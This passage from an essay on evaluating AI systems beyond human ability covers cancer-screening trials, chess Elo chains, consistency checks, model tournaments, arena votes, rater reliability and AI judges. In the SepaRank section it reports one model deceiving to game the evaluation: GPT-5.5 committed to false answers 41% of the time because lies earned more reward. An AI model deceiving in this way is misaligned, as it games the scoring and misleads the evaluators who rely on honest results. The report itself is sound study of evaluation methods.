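Researchers can get an answer sooner by using a more sensitive scan. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) offered MRI scans to women whose mammograms radiologists had judged negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. Of the 559 women who had the scan, 36 had cancer, or 64 per 1,000. An earlier Dutch trial that selected women by breast density found 16.5 per 1,000, but the two trials studied different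 populations. The AI score also combines signs of cancer with a woman's underlying risk and the chance that her breast tissue is hiding a tumour, so a high score can be useful even if the system has detected no tumour.

The largest test here is the Swedish MASAI trial. Its main result was published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers.

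There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

It did find a difference in *sensitivity*, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer that screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Including interval cancers, the totals were 7.95 and 6.76 per 1,000, so screening caught 80.5% and about 74% of them. Most of the improvement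 comes from the 1.4 additional cancers per 1,000 found at screening, and little from the drop of 0.21 in interval cancers.

Some of those additional cancers might never have caused harm, and finding them would raise the sensitivity without helping anyone. The European panel thinks most of them were worth finding, because they were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Many might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, so they wouldn't have counted as interval cancers. If so, the AI group should have fewer cancers at that round.

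MASAI measures radiologists working with AI, so a radiologist who saw nothing suspicious could still dismiss a correct warning. Testing radiologists and AI together is the right way to decide how to run a screening programme. To find out how far the AI's ability exceeds the radiologists', researchers would need to record its scores without showing them to anyone and compare them with later diagnoses.

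## Chess engines: strength measured by results

Chess programs, usually called engines, have been stronger than every human player for many years, yet people can still tell which of two engines is better, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game. The result comes within hours, whereas a cancer screening trial may wait a year or more for the diagnoses that show which warnings were right.

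### Grading moves or counting wins

Manheim imagines someone in 1970 trying to track the progress of chess programs. Mac Hack VI can already win some tournaments but is no match for a grandmaster, so grandmasters could grade the programs' moves. For decades their grades would have put the programs in roughly the right order. Manheim thinks the method would have stopped working in the late 1990s, around the time IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, because the moves grandmasters favoured weren't always the ones that won. A decade later, when all the engines were better than the best human players, the grades would have been meaningless.

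Suppose a grandmaster who can see only ten moves ahead is grading an engine that gives up its queen to force a win 25 moves later. He marks the move as a blunder and grades an engine that plays safe higher. For the same reason, Model X scored lower against radiologists' labels when it found cancers they couldn't see. Playing the engines himself wouldn't help the grandmaster much because, as Manheim points out, he couldn't necessarily tell an engine slightly better than him from one far better.

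People can measure a chess engine's strength by counting its game results, without having to understand its moves. They still write the rules, set the time limits and decide that strength means winning games.

### From results to ratings

FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the handbook of the International Chess Federation, gives a formula that closely approximates its rating tables. If one player's rating is D points above another's, then

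expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 91%. Over 100 games, the stronger player might win 85, draw 12 and lose 3, for a total score of 91.

Applying the formula in reverse converts results into ratings. A newcomer who scores 64% against opponents rated 2,800 has a rating of about 2,900. A score of 76% against them implies about 3,000, and 91% implies about 3,200.

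When a player has a perfect score, FIDE (2023) calls the rating difference "necessarily indeterminate" in its rating regulations and enters a notional 800 points. If we ignore draws, an engine with an 800-point lead would win 100 games out of 100 about 37% of the time, and one with a 1,200-point lead about 90% of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence about which lead is correct. The choice of formula also matters more when the players' ratings are far apart. For a grandmaster rated 2,650 against an opponent rated 1,900, the formula gives an expected score of 98.7%, but according to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* the official figure is 100%, so the grandmaster gains nothing by winning.

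Games against people can't measure the strength of an engine that always wins, just as easy questions can't measure the ability of someone who answers them all correctly. Such engines can instead be rated through a chain of opponents. Suppose the best human player has a rating of 2,850 and Engine 1 scores 91% against her, which gives it a rating of about 3,250. Engine 2 never plays a person but scores 91% against Engine 1, so its rating is about 3,650. Engine 3 does equally well against Engine 2 and gets about 4,050. No engine scored 100% in its match, so each match gave a usable estimate. The rating formula then predicts that Engine 3 would score 99.9% against the human champion.

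The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs by playing them against each other, calibrated its ratings in 2000 with games against people. In 2008 its top program was rated 3,238. The highest FIDE rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The Elo formula gives the program an expected score of 89% against a player with that rating, assuming that a given rating still represents the same strength on both lists.

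### What the rating leaves out

Like other scales built on an ability–difficulty model, Elo ratings have no fixed zero, and FIDE calls its own scale "an arbitrary one". Once engines stop playing people, only old games between the two connect engine ratings to human ones. A mistake in that connection would shift every engine's rating by the same amount, without affecting the differences between engines.

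The chain also depends on the formula's assumption that odds multiply. If Engine 3 has odds of 10 to 1 against Engine 2, and Engine 2 has the same odds against Engine 1, then Engine 3 should have odds of 100 to 1 against Engine 1. But Engine 3 may have learned to exploit a weakness that only Engine 2 has. Even very strong programs can have exploitable weaknesses. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) cites research in which strong programs for the board game Go lost to simple strategies designed to beat them. Games between engines further apart in the chain can test the assumption, though the results become less informative as the gap grows.

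A rating also can't show how far an engine is from perfect play, because the pool has no perfect player. Two engines with equal ratings might both play almost perfectly, or both make serious mistakes that neither can exploit. A chess rating doesn't show whether an engine can do anything else, either. Manheim mainly worries that most abilities people care about have no equivalent of a chess match. For example, two treatment plans for the same patient can't be played against each other to see which wins.

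### Finding errors without an answer key

Even in chess, results don't show which individual decisions were wrong. Fluri and colleagues look for wrong decisions by checking whether a system's answers to related questions are consistent. If a forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, the forecaster must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure means at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, even before anyone knows the result.

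In general, a person finds inputs x₁, x₂, … whose known relation P guarantees that the correct answers have a relation Q. The system f violates this rule if P(x₁, x₂, …) is true but Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) is false.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine of superhuman strength that evaluates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They used four rules:

- Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.
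- Playing the move that the engine considers best should leave the evaluation about the same.
- Playing the only legal move shouldn't change the evaluation.
- Swapping the two players' positions shouldn't change the evaluation for the player whose situation is the same.

The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
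|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If two positions have the same true value but the engine's evaluations of them differ by 0.5, at least one evaluation must be off by 0.25 or more. Such large errors were rare, but some mattered. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

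Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation cut failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A search algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so violation rates depend on how testers choose the positions. A count of violations can't replace a rating, because Fluri and colleagues also found failures in Stockfish, another superhuman engine, and concluded that a strong engine isn't necessarily consistent.

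They then asked two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast future events, and checked whether the forecasts were consistent. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to one, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. If a quantity can move in only one direction, the forecasts should reflect that. For example, the world record for the 100 metres can't get slower. The forecasts should also follow Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A). The table gives the share of cases in which the forecasts violated these rules by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

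| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The high figures for Bayes' rule are partly due to the scoring. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold. For the negation rule, the sum of the probabilities has to differ from one by 0.2. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency on reworded questions, since asking the identical question several times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations. Both models are now old, so these rates are not estimates for current models.

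A system can pass every check and still be useless. An engine that evaluates every position as 0 never violates any of the four chess rules. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance satisfies the negation and rewording rules, and it satisfies Bayes' rule because the two products that the rule sets equal are both 0.25. Regnault's test of thermometers had the same weakness, since thermometers can agree with each other and all be wrong.

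A system that improves on one check may get worse on another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a system to pass known checks may therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

These checks would still help the grader of Systems A and B. If a system gives incompatible answers to two of the 30 difficult problems, the grader knows that the system has made at least one mistake, though not which answer is wrong. The checks won't reveal a mistake that the system repeats in both answers.

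### Questions that models set for each other

A contest needs an opponent and a way to decide who won, but it doesn't have to be a board game. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), language models wrote short programs and set each other the task of predicting the output. Running a program gives the right answer, so no person has to supply it. Each model's questions had to differ from its own earlier ones, and the instructions encouraged models to find questions that they could answer and their rivals couldn't.

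Gould and colleagues tested six models and found that questions written by weaker models could reliably distinguish between stronger models. This matters for superhuman abilities because whoever writes a question doesn't have to be able to answer it, as long as something else can check the answer. The models could also write questions that favoured themselves, so a ranking may depend partly on which models take part. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) applies a related method to mathematics and has people settle disputed answers.

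*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending such contests to questions that no program can check. The obvious danger is that one model could beat another by using private information. It could ask "What number am I thinking of?", or multiply two large primes and ask its opponent to factorise the result. The opponent would fail, but the questioner would know the answer only because it had chosen the numbers itself.

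In their protocol, SepaRank, one model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. The other models, the solvers, each give a probability that the committed answer is "yes". The proposer scores higher when these probabilities are more spread out. A solver's penalty is the square of the difference between its probability and the committed answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A solver that gives 90% loses 0.01 if the answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no", while one that gives 50% loses 0.25 either way. Proposing and solving count equally toward each model's final score.

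arxiviq, in *Measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the paper, gives the proposer's reward as four times the variance of the reported probabilities. If three solvers say 90% and two say 10%, the proposer earns 0.61. If the question is about a secret number, sensible solvers all say 50% and the proposer earns nothing. This protection depends on the solvers knowing when they are guessing. If four say 50% and an overconfident fifth says 90%, the proposer earns 0.10 for a question that tests no useful ability.

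*How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, a post about the research, reports such overconfidence in ten games among 11 models. Each game had 20 rounds, with five solvers for each question. GPT-4o-mini favored the wrong answer 40% of the time and stayed confident, so its average penalty was 0.388, worse than if it had always said 50%. The proposers wrote programs in one version of the game and asked questions in ordinary language in the other. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both, and GPT-4o-mini came last.

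The models' scores had a correlation of 0.94 with their average results on existing benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the confidence intervals were wide and the models ranged from weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The comparison also covers only the range in which existing benchmarks still work, so it does not establish that the scores are accurate above that range.

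The larger problem is that solvers have to predict the committed answer, which may be false. In the version with programs, 13% of commitments didn't match what the program returned, and these earned the proposer 2.4 times as much as honest ones. GPT-5.5, the winner, was also the least honest proposer, making false commitments 41% of the time, according to arxiviq. It sometimes reused a question but switched between committing to the true answer and a false one. The choice to lie is then known only to the proposer, much like the secret number. In a separate experiment, one model committed to "no" on whether 2 + 2 equals 4, and a solver that noticed its unpredictable behaviour answered 50%.

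Some questions also had different correct answers for different solvers, such as whether the solver's own player name was on a list. Solvers of equal ability could disagree on these questions.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem from GPT-5.5. It usually committed to the true answer and added comments to 92% of its programs. Many of those comments explained the calculation, which made its questions easier and lowered its score as a proposer. arxiviq reports that in the version with programs, it ranked third at solving but fifth overall. The final score therefore reflects how readily a model misleads others as well as how well it solves problems. Scoring solvers against a program's actual output would remove the benefit of false commitments in the version with programs, but many questions in ordinary language have no output to check.

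## Human raters: judging answers by reading them

When evaluators can't check answers by running a program or seeing who wins a game, they often ask people to judge the answers. Some have people score answers one at a time, for example from 1 to 5. Public leaderboards usually show people two answers and ask them to choose the better one.

The French government's Compar:IA is a typical *arena*, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. She can continue the conversation before she votes for one model or declares a tie, and she learns which models they were only afterward. A Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) rated 116 models this way with about 137,000 French-language votes, leaving out ties. They put the ratings on the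 Elo scale with an average of 1,000. On this scale, a model rated 70 points above another should win about 60% of the votes between them.

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the platform, describes the ranking as a measure of users' relative preferences, not of performance on particular tasks. Readers need further assumptions to infer from it which model is right more often.

### When votes would measure correctness

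Suppose Model P answers 80% of questions correctly and Model Q 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only P is right on 32% of the questions, and only Q is right on 12%. If voters always choose the right answer when only one model is right, and toss a coin otherwise, P wins 60% of the votes. If they recognise the right answer only half the time, and toss a coin in all other cases, P wins 55%. P's lead shrinks from about 70 Elo points to 35, but with enough votes P still ranks above Q.

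Now suppose that voters who can't tell choose the answer with more bold text, and that Q always uses more. P then wins only 16% of the votes and trails by 288 points. Collecting more votes would make this result more precise but wouldn't correct it. The ranking can therefore be right even when voters miss many errors, provided that whatever they base their votes on instead is unrelated to which model wrote the answer.

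### Length, formatting and vocabulary

Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by adding differences in how the two answers were presented to the Bradley–Terry model. With all the measured features included, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. The odds were 16.8% higher for a more varied vocabulary and 8.3% higher for greater length. Among short answers, greater length went with 44.6% higher odds.

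These effects are small in a single vote, but they add up for a model that uses bold text in every contest. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. GPT-OSS-120B, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. Good models may also organise their answers well, in which case the adjustment removes real quality. If it removed mainly bias, the new ranking should agree better with tests of capability. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within the margin of error. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that settling this would require varying the presentation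 while keeping the content fixed. The correlation of 0.72 suggests that votes carry a good deal of information about capability, at least among models that ordinary benchmarks can still distinguish.

### What people expected to see

Raters' expectations of a model can also affect how they judge it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, assigned each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each participant first read a page describing that model, a stronger one or a weaker one. They then used their assigned model to produce an image, a message to an employer and some humorous acronyms. Before the tasks, participants who had read about a stronger model rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. After the three tasks, the gap was smaller but still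 present.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model participants actually used, and the model's description made no significant difference to it. But quality hardly predicted how participants' ratings of the model changed. It correlated at −0.01 with the change in ratings of usefulness and ease of use, and at 0.11 with the change in ratings of intelligence. The correlations with those two changes were 0.47 and 0.50 for whether the model had met expectations, and 0.47 and 0.36 for participants' growing confidence in their ability to work with it.

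Morabito and colleagues infer that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, reflect how well users' expectations were managed at least as much as they reflect the model. The experiment doesn't quite support that. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' at only about 0.30, roughly how well the human raters agreed with each other. Noise in the quality scores would make any link between quality and impressions look weaker than it is. Asking users whether a model exceeded their expectations is also close to asking whether their impression of it improved. Arena leaderboards hide the models' names until after the vote, which removes the influence of expectations unless voters recognise a model by its style.

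An answer's tone could mislead voters even when they don't know who wrote it. Morabito and colleagues cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025) as evidence that people who evaluate AI output misjudge confidence. The Compar:IA analysis doesn't measure how confident an answer sounds, so some of the effect it attributes to length or vocabulary could come from tone.

### Strict raters and broken scales

If strict raters happen to score one system and lenient raters another, the systems' averages will differ even if their answers are equally good. Votes avoid this problem because each voter compares two answers and is equally strict with both.

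Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use an extended Rasch model to separate a rater's severity from the thing rated. Their material is a collection of 50,070 online comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions, most of them on five-step scales. The model describes the choice between neighbouring responses, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log(P(higher response) / P(lower response)) = hatefulness − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for the higher response

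A rater who is one unit more severe than another has about 2.7 times lower odds of choosing the higher response to the same question about the same comment. Sachdeva and Boudol gave comments from the collection to nine language models, and all nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly more severe.

The thresholds show whether the scale itself works. "Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", so its threshold should be higher. On the question about violence, the models' thresholds were out of order, even though the models agreed with each other well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.758, above the 0.67 that Caban recommends as a minimum for exploratory work. Raters can agree on a scale that doesn't work if,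 for example, they all jump from the lowest response to the highest at about the same point, so the middle steps measure nothing. The five responses to the collection's question about genocide had already been merged into two because human raters' thresholds didn't work either.

### How unreliability limits validity

Disagreement between raters limits how well their scores can match anything else. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a "true score" plus random error, so reliability is the share of the variation that comes from true scores. Random errors in one measure are unrelated to everything in the other. They make the scores more spread out without adding to what the two measures have in common, so

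observed correlation = correlation of true scores × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If human ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the criterion has a reliability of 0.9, the limit is √0.45, or about 0.67. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how closely neural networks could match people's ratings of whether images look authentic.

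The limit on a judge's correlation with human ratings can be very low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. When the raters for each occupation were split into random halves, the two sets of averages typically correlated at only 0.049. This implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages and a limit of about 0.30, even for a judge that makes no errors. Nobody could tell from these ratings whether a judge that reached 0.25 was excellent or shared some of the workers' prejudices.

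Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate what the correlation would be without random error. With the reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40 / 0.67, or about 0.60. But the estimate is erratic when the divisor is small and uncertain. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), one of the two measures had low reliability on one task, and in 42% of resamples for that task, one version of this correction gave correlations above 1, which are impossible.

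### Why more raters may not help

Averaging makes ratings more reliable. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For r = 0.5, nine raters give a reliability of 0.9. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore distinguishes a model that agrees with the consensus as well as a typical rater does from an ideal model that always predicts the average of the whole population. The ideal model would match the consensus better than almost any individual, and ratings from enough people could show this.

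However, a "true score" is only what raters would give on average, which needn't be correct. Suppose that 20% of the variation in one rater's scores comes from how correct the answers are, 30% from a liking for polished prose that all raters share, and 50% from random error. The three sources are unrelated. The raters' agreement then improves much faster than their accuracy:

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation with correctness |
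|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The shared liking counts towards reliability because it makes raters agree. Even with an unlimited number of raters, the correlation with correctness would stay at about 0.63, and nobody could tell this from the ratings alone. With Systems A and B, too, a thousand graders will do no better than one if nobody can tell right from wrong answers to the 30 hard problems.

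A different group of raters may expose an error that members of the first group share. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models, each judged twice by crowdworkers and twice by experts. Switching between the two groups reversed the verdict on 29.8% of the items but left the ranking of the six models unchanged. The same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing a ranking of ten models. A short leaderboard can therefore look stable even when its raters often disagree about the answers.

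### When the human response is the construct

For some purposes, evaluators want to know how people respond. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) had listeners compare synthetic voices in Indian languages. Each listener heard two voices read the same text, chose between them, and then rated the details. If the construct is which voice listeners prefer, there is no hidden fact that they could miss. The sample of listeners may be unrepresentative, but better sampling can fix that. Similarly, if the construct is which answers people like, votes won by bold text aren't errors, because people did like those answers.

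This defence works even for superhuman abilities, because raters only have to be able to respond to the result, not produce it. If a system wrote funnier jokes than any comedian, we could measure its ability by how much audiences laughed, even though nobody in the audience could have written the jokes.

Judging answers by reading them works less well for helpfulness. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a database command that deletes inactive users' accounts. Without its last few words, the command deletes every user's account. A user who didn't notice the omission might rate both versions as equally helpful, then run the faulty one and lose all her data. She wanted a command that worked, so she would take back her rating once she found out that this one didn't.

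If raters would change their rating after learning some fact about an answer, it is reasonable to conclude that the construct includes that fact and that they can be wrong about it. For example, someone who praised medical advice will withdraw the praise after learning that the dose was dangerous, whereas someone who enjoys a voice will probably still enjoy it after learning how the system produced it. Most requests in an arena probably involve both kinds of judgment, since people want answers that are pleasant to read and also true.

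### AI judges

Evaluators increasingly use language models as judges, because they are cheap and may detect things that people miss. Developers usually check these judges against people. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, scores judges on 6,858 pairs of websites that AI systems built for users, and counts a judge as right if it picks the site that the user preferred. This criterion is correct if the construct is user preference. But if the construct is whether the website works, a judge is marked down for detecting a fault that the user overlooked, as Model X was when radiologists' labels were the standard.

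Experts are a better criterion where they can fully follow the work. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four language models graded 224 real exam answers by high-school students, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. A second human grader gave exactly the same mark as the first on 82% of a sample of 50, while the best model matched the human mark on 38%. The models did better on solutions written by AI, where Gemini 3 Pro's exact matches rose from 38% to 68%. The 68% figure is more relevant to measuring AI systems, and newer models may do better still. Many of Gemini's large disagreements with the graders came from giving partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow, so not all were failures to understand the mathematics.

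Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied how well a judge compares answers to problems it struggles with itself. They planted errors in good answers and had a model revise each answer twice, once with a user's comment about the error and once without. They kept the cases where only the revision with the comment had fixed the error, and asked a judge which revision was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected answer 81% of the time when a small model had written the revisions, but only 55% when a stronger model had. In real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%, but there another AI verdict determined which answer counted as corrected, and these verdicts agreed poorly with a human annotator's.

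In another test, a model correctly judged revisions of planted errors 88% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72% when it needed the comment to fix it. A judge therefore seems more likely to make mistakes on problems it can't solve itself, which are also the ones where people would most like its help.

### Agreement between AI judges

When evaluators have no trustworthy human criterion, they may check AI judges against each other. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Judges read astronomy questions, mostly generated by automated systems from older literature, and decided whether later papers had answered each one, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it. Two human raters and five language models labelled the same 90 questions.

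The two human raters gave the same label only 41% of the time or slightly more, and chance alone would have produced about 30% agreement. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17. Two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the same label for 67 of the 90 questions, with a kappa of 0.60. Measuring reliability by comparing these two models would therefore have given a kappa more than three times as high as the human raters' kappa.

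This doesn't show that the models were wrong. Kappa isn't quite a correlation, but if we treat these figures as reliabilities, we would expect even perfect models to agree with the human labels only up to about √(0.17 × 0.60), or 0.32. Both models had a kappa of 0.21 with the professional annotators, who counted as one human rater, and 0.02 with the other rater, a non-expert who had helped to build one of the systems under test. Two trained astronomers might have agreed much better. Mao attributes the disagreement to the categories, which were defined too loosely for careful readers to apply in the same way. The models may have agreed because they understood the papers better, or because they interpreted the vague definitions in the same arbitrary way.

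Where trusted answers exist, researchers can measure how often judges make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been unrelated. Five smaller and much less accurate models, each used as two judges by asking for the verdict in two different ways, made less similar errors. Those ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

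Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because the formula can't give more than 1/ρ independent judges, or about 1.8 for a correlation of 0.56. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so if most people misread a sentence, a model that read it correctly would be marked wrong. This risk is small for everyday sentences but serious for problems that most people can't solve.

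Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which errors judges share. For Systems A and B, the 70 checkable problems could serve as that set. The findings might not hold for the other 30, because judges may well make different mistakes, or share more of them, on problems nobody can check. People can still use a judge they don't fully trust if it points to a specific alleged error they can check themselves.

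## Psychological tests given to AI models

Psychologists also measure things that no rater can see, such as anxiety and intelligence, and they rarely have a perfect criterion to check their tests against. AI researchers have borrowed psychologists' tests and statistics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a proposal by 33 authors who tested AI systems for the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. The results, from 2025 or earlier, showed a "jagged" profile. The systems did well on tests that relied on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. Such a profile is hard to interpret unless each test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

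### What makes a test valid

An employer can use a block-moving test without knowing what it measures, as long as people with high scores turn out to be good workers. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case in which nobody accepts any single criterion as adequate. In the paper's hypothetical example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, a pattern that anxiety explains better than ambition does.

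Psychologists call the set of relations that a theory predicts for a construct its *nomological network*. *The Nomological Network*, by Trochim, translates the term as "lawful network". A failed prediction doesn't show which part is wrong. If two tests of the same construct don't correlate, either test could be bad, or the theory of the construct could be wrong. Psychologists can also come to trust a successful test over the evidence that first supported it, through the same epistemic iteration as with thermometers. They first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists looked for an explanation other than a faulty test.

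A network could help compare Systems A and B. If B has more of the ability that the 30 hard problems require, it should also do better at related work that people can check, such as writing programs that run correctly. Better results on that work would be indirect evidence that B is better, but wouldn't establish the scores of 80 and 95.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued for a broader concept of validity that also covers how people use scores and the social consequences. On this kind of view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores rather than to the test itself. Reynolds (2026) applies this view to AI in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A benchmark of legal questions may support the claim that a model will answer similar questions correctly, but it gives much less support to the claim that lawyers will catch the mistakes in memos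 written by a product built on that model. Reynolds cites vendors who used the design of their legal research tools as grounds for advertising them as free of hallucinations. A later evaluation found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed the definition that Stanford AIMS Lab uses, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores to vary. The paper contrasts this definition with theories that focus on evidence, meaning and correlation. The definition excludes the consequences of using a test, so an accurate mathematics test can still be valid when a company foolishly uses it to choose a medical adviser. Messick would say that the scores lack validity for that purpose.

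This disagreement is largely about how to use the word "validity". Borsboom's definition and Cronbach and Meehl's network are compatible if we take the definition as the condition a test must meet to be valid and the network as a way to find out whether the test meets it.

Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify validity, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. An AI researcher who borrows a human test may therefore be using one that nobody has adequately validated even for people.

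### Are abilities quantities?

In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh say that a test is valid for an attribute if the sentence "scores on the test measure the attribute" is true, and that this depends on what "measure" means. In physics, measuring usually means finding the amount of a quantity. Joel Michell objects that psychologists assume mental attributes are quantities without having shown it. Two rods laid end to end have a length equal to the sum of their lengths, but there is no comparable way to combine two people's reasoning. Being able to rank people by their reasoning doesn't show that reasoning is a quantity, because things can have an order without having amounts.

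The theory of *conjoint measurement* offers a way to test for quantities without laying anything end to end. Here are invented success rates for three models that have each attempted three questions many times:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 70% | 55% | 50% |
| Model S | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Model T | 45% | 40% | 20% |

All three questions put the models in the same order, and all three models find question 1 easiest and question 3 hardest. Suppose that the chance of success rises with ability minus difficulty. Model S does better on question 1 than R does on question 2, and R does better on question 3 than T does on question 1. If the letters stand for abilities and d₁, d₂ and d₃ for difficulties, then

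S − d₁ > R − d₂ and R − d₃ > T − d₁

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives S − d₃ > T − d₂. Model S should therefore do better on question 3 than T does on question 2, but S scores 30% and T scores 40%. No set of abilities and difficulties could produce this table, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

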